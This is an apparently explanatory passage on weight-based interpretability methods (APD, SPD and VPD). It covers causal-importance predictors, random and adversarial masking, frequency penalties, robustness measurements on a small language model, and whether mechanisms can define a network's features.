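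Gradient estimates of the effect of removing a component can also be badly wrong. The standard example is the softmax, the function that an attention head uses to turn its scores for different tokens into positive weights that sum to 1. With only two tokens, the weight on the first depends on the difference *z* between their scores and equals 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). Suppose a single component produces a difference of 10. The weight on the first token is then 0.99995, and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.000045. The gradient estimate for removing the component is 10 times the slope, or 0.00045. But removing it would reduce the difference to zero and the weight to 0.5, a drop of about 0.5. The estimate is about 1,100 times too small, so APD may leave out the component even though it determines which token the head attends to.

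This happens in real language models. *AtP* (2024) tested related gradient estimates of the effect of replacing an activation from one prompt with its value from another. In a model with 12 billion parameters, the estimates badly understated the effects of many query and key activations, which feed directly into the softmax. Computing the change in the softmax exactly, and using gradients only for the rest of the network, greatly reduced the number of misses. The paper also identifies a second kind of error, which occurs when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If an activation raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its total effect is 0.1. A gradient that overstates the indirect part by 10 percent gives an estimate of 0.01, ten times too small.

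Researchers still use such estimates because direct tests take a lot of compute in large models, but they now check the estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes screening all the parts with gradients, flagging the unreliable estimates, and correcting only those with a second-order calculation. Errors do more damage in APD than in a one-off analysis because APD also uses the ranking to choose which components to train. If it selects the wrong component, training pushes that component to take over the function of the one left out.

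The simplicity loss also has the side effect of penalizing components for their size. In the example above, shrinking a singular value from 4 to 1 halves the penalty, although the rank is still one. APD can therefore lower its loss by making components smaller without making them simpler, and in the toy model of superposition the components came out 7 to 11 percent too short. The shrunken components no longer add up to the trained weights, so others must make up the difference. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the simplicity and faithfulness losses conflict.

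### How SPD works

SPD splits each weight matrix *W*<sup>l</sup> into *C* subcomponents, each with its own write vector *u* and read vector *v*:

$$W^l\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_c^l\,(v_c^l)^\top$$

*C* may be larger than the rank of the matrix, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD, apart from an average over the weights. A penalty on rank is no longer necessary because no subcomponent can exceed rank one. However, SPD splits larger mechanisms into parts. It represents a rotation of a plane as two subcomponents, and a mechanism that spans three layers as at least three. To recover the whole mechanism, a researcher has to group the subcomponents that are needed on the same inputs. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues could do this without an algorithm because they already knew the correct mechanisms in their toy models.

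SPD also needs the causal importance *g* of each subcomponent on every input. This is the lowest value that the subcomponent's mask may take on that input. Measuring it directly would take impractically many removals, so SPD trains small networks to predict it. Each subcomponent has its own predictor, whose only input is the inner product of the subcomponent's read vector with the activations entering the matrix. In most of the experiments, the predictor had one hidden layer of 16 neurons.

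A clipping function then keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. A raw result of −0.4 becomes 0, 0.2 stays as it is, and 1.3 becomes 1. SPD needs predictions that can reach 0 and 1, and the smooth S-shaped curve commonly used for this purpose would only approach them. However, a prediction in one of the clipping function's flat regions produces no gradient and can get stuck there. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore gave the flat regions a slight slope, below 0 when computing masks and above 1 when computing the penalty on *g*. Masks can usually go slightly below 0 without harm if the subcomponent does nothing on that input, but if the penalty used negative values of *g*, training would no longer push the importances to 0.

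With the predictions in hand, SPD draws a random number *r* between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input, every value being equally likely, and computes the mask:

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r$$

If *g* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, the mask is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the subcomponent contributes at 60 percent of its strength. Other draws of *r* can give a mask anywhere from 0.2 to 1.

SPD runs the network with all of its subcomponents masked in this way. The stochastic reconstruction loss is the difference between the resulting output and the target network's output. One draw per input at each training step was enough, because the draws accumulate quickly. The smallest experiment had more than 160 million draws, from 40,000 steps with 4,096 inputs each.

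Masking the whole network at once makes the loss noisy, since a change in the output could come from any of the masks. SPD therefore adds a layerwise loss, which masks one matrix at a time but still compares the final outputs. Leaving the other matrices intact is the same as drawing *r* = 1 for all their subcomponents, provided that each matrix's subcomponents sum to it. The layerwise loss thus tests special cases of the same condition and should barely change which decomposition is best.

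The last term is a penalty on the causal importances themselves, so the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\sum_{l,c}|g_c^l(x)|^p$$

Training adjusts the read vectors, the write vectors and the predictors together.

### Why the importances don't all fall to zero

Without the penalty, the predictors could output 1 for every subcomponent. Every mask would then be 1, and the reconstruction would be perfect as long as the subcomponents summed to the trained weights. The penalty alone would push every *g* to 0. The useful solutions lie between these extremes because lowering *g* increases the reconstruction error for some subcomponents but not for others.

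A very small case shows how the balance works. Suppose the correct output is 1 and a single subcomponent produces all of it, so that a mask of *m* gives an output of *m*. The squared error is then (1 − *g*)²(1 − *r*)², which averages (1 − *g*)²/3 over the random draws. With a penalty of *βg*, the total is

$$\frac{(1-g)^2}{3}+\beta g$$

and it is lowest at *g* = 1 − 3*β*/2. For *β* = 0.003, *g* settles at 0.9955. Now suppose that a second subcomponent has no effect on this input. Its mask never changes the output, so the first term disappears and even a tiny penalty takes its *g* to 0. The same penalty separates the two subcomponents almost perfectly.

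If *β* is too high, the separation fails. The needed subcomponent's importance drops to 0.7 at *β* = 0.2, and to 0 at *β* = 2/3 and above. Bushnaq and colleagues saw both kinds of failure in the network with 100 functions. A single active function brought in many subcomponents when the penalty was too weak, while too strong a penalty pushed importances far below 1 and raised the reconstruction error.

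The penalty also shapes the subcomponents. In the 2-by-2 example from the first section, the importances over the two inputs add up to 2 for the better split and 3 for the column split. If training started from the column split, the penalty would keep pushing the importances down, the masks would then cause errors, and gradient descent could reduce these errors by turning the read and write vectors towards the better split.

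Splitting a subcomponent in half doesn't lower SPD's penalty if the network still needs both halves at full strength. Each half then has an importance of 1, so the penalty rises from 1 to 2. By contrast, in a sparse autoencoder with a squared penalty, replacing one latent of strength 1 with two identical latents of strength ½ lowers the penalty from 1 to ¼ + ¼ = ½. Bushnaq and colleagues give this difference as the likely reason SPD worked with *p* = 2.

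### Why the prediction isn't the mask

The masks include random numbers because the predictors are small neural networks. If *g* itself were the mask, each subcomponent would run at its predicted importance, and the predictors could do part of the computation.

Suppose a layer passes a two-dimensional vector on unchanged, and its inputs have length 1 and point at 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees. The layer's matrix is the identity, which is the sum of two subcomponents, one for each axis. A diagonal input needs both. A false decomposition could instead have four subcomponents, each of which reads and writes along one of the four input directions. These sum to twice the identity, so two more subcomponents, the negatives of the two axis pieces, have to correct the total. If *g* is the mask, the predictors can switch on only the subcomponent that matches the input. The output is then always right and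 each input needs just one subcomponent, so the false decomposition scores better than the true one, even though the original layer applies the same matrix whatever the input's direction.

This trick fails when the masks are random. For the input at 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71), the matching subcomponent gives the right answer on its own, but the others are now added back at random strengths. If the horizontal and vertical pieces have masks of 0.9 and 0.4, and their negatives have masks of 0.2 and 0.5, the output becomes (1.20, 0.64). The predictors can't prevent this, because an importance of 0 allows a subcomponent to be removed but doesn't guarantee it. They can stop the interference only by raising the other importances, which increases the penalty. The true decomposition avoids this problem because its two subcomponents keep their full strength on diagonal inputs, and any surplus ones can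 shrink to zero.

For the same reason, a more powerful predictor needn't undermine the method. An APD author had made the same argument about procedures for choosing components. Bushnaq and colleagues contrast the method with sparse autoencoders, where a very complex detector raises the question of whether the network itself represents the feature.

### What changed from APD to SPD

| | APD | SPD |
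|---|---|---|
| Unit learned | A component of any rank that can span the whole network | A rank-one piece of a single matrix, for later grouping |
| Test of use | Gradients at the intact weights, then a cut at the top *k* | Trained predictions of importance, checked by random removals |
| Settings to choose | *k*, number of components, weights of the losses, power in the rank penalty | Number of subcomponents, weights of the losses, power in the importance penalty, number of draws |
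| Memory cost | About one copy of the network per component | One read vector and one write vector per subcomponent |

Bushnaq and colleagues found SPD's settings much easier to choose, although there are no fewer of them. The closest counterpart to *k* is *β*₃, the weight of the importance penalty, which doesn't fix the number of active subcomponents in advance. In an ideal case with no noise or interference, any value of *β*₃ just above zero should work.

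They suggest several further reasons for the improvement, which they didn't test separately. Every subcomponent receives corrections on almost every input, because even one with an importance of 0 is usually partly present. A subcomponent that the predictor wrongly marks as idle can therefore recover, whereas APD would have left it out. SPD also avoids shrinkage, because it penalises the importances rather than the sizes of the matrices. An importance of 0.95 allows a reduction of up to 5 percent but doesn't make the subcomponent itself smaller.

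SPD still trains with gradients, but it computes them in runs where parts of the network are actually removed. For the attention head with a score difference of 10, a mask of 0.1 reduces the difference to 1 and the weight on the first token to 0.73, an error that SPD can detect. A mask of 0.5 reduces the difference to 5, which still leaves a weight of 0.993. An importance of about 0.5 would therefore describe this component well, since the head can lose half of the score difference but not all of it.

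Some of the earlier problems remain in a milder form. Goodfire acknowledged that SPD's results still depended noticeably on its settings and that it required a nontrivial amount of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend settings that keep the reconstruction error no larger than interference could plausibly explain and that let at least some importances reach 1 on most inputs. They also suggest inserting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into a language model and checking whether SPD finds it.

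Each predictor receives only a measure of how strongly the activations match its subcomponent's read vector. A later layer may cancel or ignore what the subcomponent writes, so the predictor may have to assign it a high importance even on inputs where it isn't needed. Bushnaq and colleagues proposed giving the predictors information from the whole network. The penalty also favours mechanisms confined to one layer, because it grows with the number of matrices a mechanism spans.

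The random draws are also a weakness because they almost never remove all the idle subcomponents at once. With 100 idle subcomponents, the average mask is almost always between 0.4 and 0.6, so SPD trains almost entirely on combinations in which they are, on average, about half present. The chance that all 100 masks fall below 0.1 is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues compared random masks with the lowest masks allowed, using a language model whose prediction loss on held-out text was 2.71 before decomposition. Random masks raised the loss to 2.84. Setting every mask to its predicted importance, the lowest value allowed, raised it to 2.99, even though VPD had trained that decomposition on deliberately harmful removals as well as random ones.

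## Testing removals against the worst case

SPD's random removals were enough to recover the mechanisms of toy models. On language models, Bushnaq and colleagues found decompositions that did well under random removals but very badly under other removals that the strict condition also covers. They designed VPD to search for such harmful removals and train on them too.

### How an average hides the worst cases

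The strict condition applies to every permitted combination of masks, whereas SPD's loss is an average over random combinations. The two agree only if the average error is exactly zero. In practice some error always remains, and the same average could come from small errors on all the combinations or very large errors on a few.

For language models, the error is the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions of the next token. This is the average, over all possible tokens, of the natural logarithm of the original probability divided by the altered probability, weighted by the original probability. Identical predictions give a divergence of 0. A divergence of 1 means that the tokens' probabilities have fallen by about 63 percent on a geometric average with the same weights. If one random draw in a million has a divergence of 25, it adds only 0.000025 to the average over all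 draws, so gradient descent will hardly correct it.

When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions on random masks alone, a deliberate search found permitted masks with an error worse than random. They also repeated their main language-model decomposition with the same settings but without the search for harmful masks. The original run, which included the search, kept the model's predictions much more accurate when the idle subcomponents were close to fully removed, a condition that random masks almost never produce.

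### Searching for harmful masks

VPD keeps SPD's formula for the mask, *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*, but chooses some of the values of *r* by gradient ascent. It runs the network with the current masks, computes how the KL divergence changes with each *r*, and moves each *r* a little in the direction that increases the divergence. Any value that falls below 0 is reset to 0, and any value that rises above 1 is reset to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has a mask of 1 whatever the value of *r*, so the search can increase the divergence only through subcomponents that the predictor has marked as wholly or partly removable.

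Training then adjusts the subcomponents and the predicted importances to lower the error that the search has just raised. If removing a set of subcomponents greatly increases the error, training can either change the subcomponents to prevent this increase or raise their importances so that the search can no longer remove them.

Each step of the search requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a thorough search for every batch would be very slow. VPD saves time by continuing the previous batch's search on each new batch. A training batch has 64 slots, each holding a 512-token text, and VPD stores a separate *r* for every subcomponent at every position in every slot, about 1.3 billion numbers. At each training step, the search starts from these stored values and updates them three times using the new texts. With a step size of 0.01, an *r* typically takes more than thirty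 batches to move from one end of its range to the other.

The risk of this shortcut is that training might move the stored masks to values that do little damage, while other masks remain just as harmful. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate the decomposition with a search that starts from scratch. The stored masks gave a divergence of 0.57 at the end of training, compared with 0.93 for a new search on held-out text and only 0.24 for random masks. Part of the gap between the stored masks and the new search may come from a difference in procedure, since training masks only a random selection of the 24 weight matrices at a time.

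VPD still trains on random masks, weighted equally with the adversarial ones. The random masks keep training from stalling early on and from reducing ordinary accuracy to improve the worst cases. Randomly selecting matrices replaces SPD's layerwise loss, which needed a separate run for every matrix.

### The remainder and the predictor

SPD's subcomponents only approximately add up to the original matrix. VPD makes the sum exact by adding a remainder, the delta component, to each matrix:

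$$\Delta^l=W^l-\sum_c u_c^l(v_c^l)^\top$$

A remainder also made the decomposition into unrelated experts possible, so VPD restricts it. Its importance is always 0, and the search may remove it to any degree. The output therefore has to be right without the remainder, so the remainder can't contain anything the network needs. It also can't be there just to cancel out false subcomponents, because the output has to be right when the remainder is present too. Because the tests are imperfect and the remainder can have any rank, VPD also penalises its squared size. In the language model, leaving out all the remainders raised the prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.72.

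VPD also replaces SPD's separate small importance predictors with a single transformer, which receives the activations entering all 24 matrices at every position in the text. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model being studied.

Bushnaq and colleagues also dropped SPD's slightly negative masks, which made training unstable. Masks now stop at 0, but a subcomponent with a mask of 0 still receives a weak correction whenever raising its importance would reduce the error. They found that this largely fixed a problem in the SPD experiments, where too strong an importance penalty split subcomponents spuriously.

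The power *p* in the importance penalty now falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. At *p* = 2, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, and training is easier because small importances are barely penalized. The same importance adds about 0.4 when *p* reaches 0.4, which brings the penalty closer to counting the subcomponents in use.

The full loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}+\tfrac12\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}+\beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\text{remainder}}$$

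For the language model, *β*₃ was 0.0002, *β*₄ was 0.0001 and *β*₅ was ten million. *β*₅ is so large because the remainder loss is an average squared error per weight, which had fallen to 0.0000024 by the end. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the exact value of *β*₅ matters little, but that the importance penalty and the two learning rates (one for the decomposition, one for the search) usually need careful tuning.

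### Unrelated circuits in one matrix

Removal tests can't detect when a single subcomponent performs several unrelated functions. The frequency term addresses this problem, which can occur even though each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix and therefore limited in complexity.

*Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a network where this happens. The network contains many circuits (small computations, each with its own weights), and exactly one of them runs at a time. Each layer is divided into blocks of neurons. The data start in one block, and a large negative input switches off every block in the next layer except one. The data move to that block, then back to the first, and keep alternating between the two. Each pair of blocks forms a different circuit.

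Bushnaq and colleagues consider a version with 64 circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide. The circuits form groups of eight that share the same starting neurons or the same target neurons. Suppose that eight circuits read along the same vector *v* and write along *u*₁ to *u*₈. Their sum is

$$u_1v^\top+\dots+u_8v^\top=(u_1+\dots+u_8)v^\top$$

which is a single rank-one matrix. An input that uses any one of the eight circuits needs this matrix. If the circuits had separate subcomponents, the input would need only the matching one. Either way the input needs one subcomponent, so the importance penalty is the same and training has no incentive to separate them.

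The frequency penalty breaks the tie by charging more per use for a subcomponent that is important more often. Let *s*<sub>c</sub> be the sum of a subcomponent's importances, each raised to the power *p*, over all the positions in a batch. When every importance is 0 or 1, *s*<sub>c</sub> is the number of positions that need the subcomponent. Leaving out a constant factor, the penalty is

$$\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$$

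Suppose each of the eight circuits runs at 100 positions in a batch. The merged subcomponent has *s* = 800 and a penalty of about 7,717. The eight separate ones have *s* = 100 each and a total penalty of about 5,327. Separating them lowers the penalty by about 3 per use, because log₂ 8 = 3.

The penalty doesn't reward cutting a single mechanism into equal shares, since every input would still need all of them.

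The justification for the logarithm is that a frequently used subcomponent has to be stored more precisely. Suppose rounding its entries causes a small error each time the network uses it, and this error grows with the square of the rounding. If the network uses the subcomponent four times as often, the rounding must be half as large to keep the total error the same, which takes one more bit per number. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best choice. Their practical reason for using it was that some earlier decompositions contained subcomponents with two unrelated roles, one for inputs along the read vector and one for inputs pointing the opposite way. When the penalty is too weak, they still tend to get fewer subcomponents, with more mixed roles.

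### Joining explanations of different inputs

The strict condition lets researchers combine the explanation of one input, the set *S*₁, with that of another, *S*₂. On the first input, the members of *S*₂ that aren't in *S*₁ have an importance of 0. The combined network keeps them at full strength and removes everything outside the two sets. The strict condition covers this case because it's one of the combinations of removals that the condition includes. The same is true on the second input, with *S*₁ and *S*₂ swapped.

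Joining the explanations of two positions removes subcomponents very differently from random masking. In the language model, VPD marked an average of 205 subcomponents as important at each position, out of roughly 10,000 that were ever in use. Joining two explanations therefore typically keeps at most about 410 subcomponents and removes the other 9,600 completely. Random masks would leave most of those 9,600 partly in place, at about half strength on average. Passing the random test therefore gives little evidence about whether a decomposition's explanations can be joined.

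Also, joining explanations only requires protection against the combinations that arise from real sets of explanations, rather than every possible combination. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a better search might focus on sums of the subcomponents that matter for other inputs in the same batch. They don't know whether their current decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model, mainly because nobody knows how much robustness that requires.

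### Why complete robustness asks too much

A network with many circuits in superposition can't satisfy the strict condition perfectly. *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes a way to pack many small circuits into one larger network. An idle circuit's weights stay in the matrices. Signals from the active circuits leak into the idle ones, and in the next layer the idle circuits' weights carry some of that signal back as noise. The noise from different idle circuits is mostly uncorrelated, so the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of circuits.

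Take 1,000 idle circuits, each of which adds either +0.01 or −0.01 to an output whose proper value is 1. With random signs, the sum has a typical size of

$$0.01\times\sqrt{1000}\approx0.3$$

If the network can tolerate this much noise, it can also tolerate random masks, which change the output by even less, typically about 0.18. But an adversarial search for harmful masks can use the signs of the contributions to remove the roughly 500 circuits with negative contributions and keep the rest. This leaves noise of about 500 × 0.01 = 5, which overwhelms the output. With 10,000 idle circuits, the random sum would be about 1, and the sum after the adversarial search would be about 50.

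Each of these circuits is idle in the ordinary sense, and removing any one changes the output by 1 percent. If VPD required complete robustness, it would have to mark hundreds of them as important on every input. The explanation would be more faithful in a literal sense, but too long to be useful.

Using rank-one pieces makes the test even stricter. If the two pieces of a rank-two component cancel on some input, the whole component can be removed but neither piece can be removed alone, so VPD would have to mark both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how often this matters. They suggest that a future method could group the pieces during training so the search would remove them together.

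### One mask for many inputs

The main remedy for the noise problem is to make the adversary use the same *r* for a given subcomponent on every input in a batch. An idle circuit may add +0.01 on one input and −0.01 on the next, and with a shared *r* the adversary can't choose the best sign for each input.

In the example, suppose the signs are independent across 128 inputs and the adversary wants to push the output up on all of them. It does best by keeping only the circuits whose average contribution is positive. These averages are small, so the total push is only about 0.35 per input, down from 5. Suppose instead that 500 of the circuits always add 0.01 and the other 500 always subtract it. The two halves cancel in the intact network, but the adversary can remove the negative half on every input, so a shared mask still pushes the output up by 5. Sharing the mask therefore greatly weakens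 attacks that exploit noise, but attacks on systematic faults remain as strong as before.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the restriction by how people would use a decomposition. An engineer who wants a model to forget some of its biology might remove subcomponents that matter only in biological contexts. That choice doesn't depend on the noise on a legal text, for example, so it is very unlikely to align with that noise. Even if it did, it would damage the model's behaviour only on that text, whereas a systematic fault could damage it on many unrelated texts.

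VPD shares masks in this literal sense only during evaluation. In training, each position in each slot has its own stored values, but the text in each slot keeps changing, so values that exploit noise in a single text should soon stop working.

### How robust the language-model decomposition is

Bushnaq and colleagues measured robustness on a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each, using shared masks and searches of increasing length. The table's last column converts each divergence into the geometric average factor by which the expected tokens' probabilities fall.

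| Search steps | KL divergence | Probability falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 46 |
| 160 | 25.3 | 93 billion |
| 320 | 40.2 | about 3 × 10¹⁷ |

After 20 steps the damaged model still writes text that isn't complete nonsense. After 160 steps its predictions are far worse than giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, which would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues got a divergence of 67.2 by setting all the weight matrices to zero. They describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160 or more.

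The number of steps measures search effort, not how much is removed. Bushnaq and colleagues usually use smaller steps in longer searches, so the extra steps allow finer tuning. They also call their search method relatively primitive. A better one might find equally harmful masks in fewer steps, so even the figure for 320 steps is a lower limit on the worst case.

The adversary had to use the same masks for every text in the batch, so it couldn't tailor its choices to a single text. This makes harmless noise a less convincing explanation for the collapse. But the adversary had tens of thousands of subcomponents to work with and only 128 texts, so it may still have exploited chance patterns in the batch. Applying the same masks to new texts would help show whether it did. If the damage carried over, the decomposition would have a systematic fault.

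Bushnaq and colleagues are not sure how much robustness is enough. As a practical standard, they propose that the decomposition should withstand the removals people are likely to make when studying or editing the model, on the inputs those people care about. They would tolerate an occasional failure if it affected only a few inputs. They don't expect or want complete robustness, but they suspect that a substantially better result than the one in the table is possible.

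The practical standard is reasonable for editing, where an engineer can try the edit and measure the side effects. It is harder to apply to an explanation of the whole model, because joining thousands of explanations produces combinations that nobody listed in advance.

### Whether unmarked components are unused

Later papers, including the one by Cao and colleagues and *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), still describe unmarked subcomponents as simply removable. *Targeted Recovery* adapts the method to find only the mechanisms behind a chosen subset of the data.

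The measurements support a weaker claim. An importance of 0 predicts that removing the subcomponent, alone or in the kinds of combination covered in training, will do little harm, but the subcomponent may still contribute something. In the example with 1,000 circuits, each idle circuit is negligible, yet a well-chosen set of 500 determines the output. Subcomponents with an importance of 0 have some effect even when no adversary chooses which ones to remove. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed all of them and kept the rest at full strength, the language model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94.

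They accept this consequence. In their view, idle circuits in superposition really are somewhat involved in the computation, but this matters only for extremely rare combinations of removals and inputs. They consider it worthwhile to leave these circuits out, because the description is then far shorter and still mostly faithful.

This makes "unused" a matter of degree, but VPD's importances reflect the degree poorly because training pushes most of them towards 0 or 1. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest instead training the predictor to give each subcomponent a cutoff based on how much it affects the output. A researcher could then choose a short description with only the most influential subcomponents or include more, up to a description that fully reproduces the model's performance.

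## From mechanisms to features

For each input, a decomposition gives a short list of the components that the network needs. In the APD paper, Braun and colleagues use these lists to define a network's features. They suggest that features are the properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms, and say this definition "seems to overcome" the problems of older ones.

Researchers using sparse autoencoders first look for features in the activations, then try to work out how the weights connect them. The proposal is to identify mechanisms first, using conditions that don't refer to features, and then define features in terms of them.

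Braun and colleagues' definition also changes what kind of thing a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses of the word, all of which refer to parts of the model: a neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a node in a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites an argument by Williams that the word causes confusion because it can mean either the vehicle of a representation (the internal state that carries the information) or its content (what the information is about). Braun and colleagues put features on the content side, so "contains an open bracket" could be a feature, but a vector or a set of weights could not.

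### Three older definitions

*Toy Models of Superposition* considered three definitions, and Braun and colleagues object to each of them.

If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "contains a cat or a car" is as good a feature as "contains a cat", although only the second looks like a basic abstraction.

Defining a feature instead as a property that humans can interpret would exclude concepts that people don't yet have. For example, one subcomponent of the decomposed language model is active on short passages where a closing delimiter still seems to be missing, but Bushnaq and colleagues couldn't work out which delimiters were involved. Because the network uses this subcomponent, the network has a feature under the mechanism-first definition, even though nobody can name it.

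A feature could also be defined as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. This definition lets a small network have features without a separate neuron for each. Braun and colleagues find it somewhat circular, because it defines something in one network by what happens in other networks. The definition may also fail for features with several dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged on a circle. A component of rank two could read the whole plane of the circle, but Braun and colleagues left this case to future work.

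The "cat or car" example shows how the new definition is supposed to work. Suppose a layer receives (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a car, never both at once, and has the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

A cat produces (3, 0) and a car produces (0, 2). If we split the matrix into two rank-one pieces, we need only one of them for each input. With the settings used earlier (*C* = 1,024 and *α* = 8), merging the pieces would add 8 bits to the description of every input. The network therefore has a cat mechanism and a car mechanism, and "cat or car" isn't one of its features.

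Braun and colleagues make an exception for networks with machinery dedicated to "cat or car". Suppose the matrix is the single row (1 1), so that cats and cars both produce the number 1, and a later matrix turns this number into an output. The later matrix then receives the same input for both. If nothing else in the network distinguishes cats from cars, the network needs the same pieces of the later matrix for both, and the feature of each of those pieces is "cat or car".

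The row (1 1) could be one piece that reads along (1, 1), or two pieces that read along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each input needs one piece either way. APD's description length is slightly shorter for the single piece because the dictionary has one fewer entry. VPD's frequency penalty is lower for the pair. In a batch with 100 cats and 100 cars, it is about 1,332 for the pair and 1,530 for the single piece. The two methods can therefore differ on whether "cat or car" is a feature of this matrix.

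### Four claims behind the definition

Braun and colleagues don't set out a formal argument, but their proposal relies on four claims:

1. The network's weights divide into mechanisms.
2. There is a fact about which mechanisms the network uses on each input.
3. The inputs that use a given mechanism have a property in common.
4. This property is what researchers have been trying to pick out with the word "feature".

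The removal tests only approximately support the division into mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that networks other than toy models have any "ground truth" mechanisms.

The division also depends on the data. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* reports a test of this in the same language model. The method looked for the subcomponents needed to complete two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", first together and then separately. Of the 77 subcomponents found with both prompts, 69 had a close match in the separate runs: 18 with the numpy prompt only, 19 with the pandas prompt only and 32 with both. Most of the features therefore changed little with the data, although the two prompts are very similar. According to the paper, subcomponents found on narrow data also aren't identical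 to those found on the full data, because they cover only the part of activation space that the narrow data occupy.

Varied data doesn't always help separate circuits. In the discussion under *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, one of VPD's developers wrote that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the network used all of them on every token. Under this definition, circuits that the network always uses together have the same feature, even if they do unrelated things.

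The boundaries of a feature depend on how much accuracy one will give up for a shorter description. Bushnaq and colleagues kept only subcomponents whose importance exceeded a cutoff. When they raised the cutoff from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.5, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.94 to 2.95 and then to 3.02. With a higher cutoff, each subcomponent is kept on fewer inputs, so its feature is narrower. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, which accompanies an interview with Sharkey, says more generally that any decomposition is approximate because it divides something continuous into discrete parts.

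Cao and colleagues learn features of the activations and pieces of the weights together, with one set of coefficients for both, because they think activations are needed to choose among the many possible decompositions. If they are right, researchers could still define a feature as whatever activates a mechanism, but they couldn't find the mechanisms first and then use them to identify the features.

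### Two meanings of "active"

Bushnaq and colleagues use two measures of whether a subcomponent is active. One is its causal importance, which shows how far the output depends on keeping it. The other is the subcomponent activation, which depends only on the subcomponent and the vector *x* entering its matrix:

$$a=\lVert u\rVert\,(v^\top x)$$

The activation's absolute value is the length of the vector that the subcomponent writes. In the first section's example, *u* = (3, 1), *v* = (1, 2) and *x* = (1, 1) give an output of (9, 3) and an activation of about 9.5. The activation can be large while the importance is zero, because later parts of the network may suppress or not use what the subcomponent writes. Small interactions of this kind are common in superposition.

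The definition needs causal importance rather than activation. A property that produces a large activation with no effect on the output hasn't brought a mechanism into use. Defining features by activation would also make nearly every feature present to some degree on nearly every input, since *x* is rarely exactly perpendicular to the read vector. The drawback of causal importance is that a single layer is no longer enough to tell whether a feature is present, because that depends on the rest of the network and, in practice, on the predictor's estimate.

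The language model's subcomponent 1.attn.q:308 shows the difference clearly. It belongs to the query matrix of attention layer 1 (the second of four layers, numbered from 0). It activates strongly on most copula verbs, which link a subject to a description, such as "is", "seems" and "remains". But it is usually unimportant in phrases like "he was excited" and "the challenge is enormous", and tends to be important in phrases like "it was announced" and "there is a theorem". Its feature is therefore "copula verb" when judged by activation, but closer to "copula verb after *it*, *there* or *here*" when judged by importance. These are features of a single subcomponent because Bushnaq and colleagues usually interpreted subcomponents without grouping them into larger components.

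The way attention works explains the discrepancy. A head's score for attending from the current token to an earlier one is a sum over all pairs of query and key subcomponents. Each pair contributes a product of three numbers:

$$(v_q^\top x_{\text{now}})\,(u_q^\top R\,u_k)\,(v_k^\top x_{\text{earlier}})$$

The middle number depends only on the weights and on the distance between the tokens, which the matrix *R* encodes. The last number is close to zero unless the earlier token matches the key subcomponent's read vector, so a copula verb alone isn't enough to make the query subcomponent matter.

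Bushnaq and colleagues found two attention-key subcomponents that interact strongly with 1.attn.q:308, mainly in one of the layer's six heads. One of them, 1.attn.k:218, is active on the word "it". The other, 1.attn.k:485, responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Bushnaq and colleagues inferred from example texts and calculated interaction strengths that 1.attn.q:308 and 1.attn.k:218 together detect "it" followed by a copula verb. They haven't yet studied what the later layers do with the result.

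They call the detector overzealous because a verb may attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This is a problem for the claim that mechanism-first features are what researchers mean by "feature". If the feature is whatever activates the mechanism, it includes the unrelated cases, so the detector never makes a mistake and just has an odd feature, something like "copula verb with an *it* somewhere before it". Many researchers would prefer to say that the detector detects "it is" and sometimes makes mistakes.

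Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. One common answer is based on what a representation is for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes representations as internal components whose function is to encode information about something outside the system, and a component can fail to perform its function. Braun and colleagues' definition has no such standard of error. One could add such a standard by counting only the inputs on which a mechanism improves the network's predictions, but nobody has tested whether this would give sensible features.

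### Steps that match no obvious property

The inputs that use a mechanism trivially share the property of using it. This property is a function of the input, as in the oldest and most permissive definition of a feature, although each mechanism now has only one such function. The claim that these inputs share a property is interesting only if we can describe the property without referring to the mechanism.

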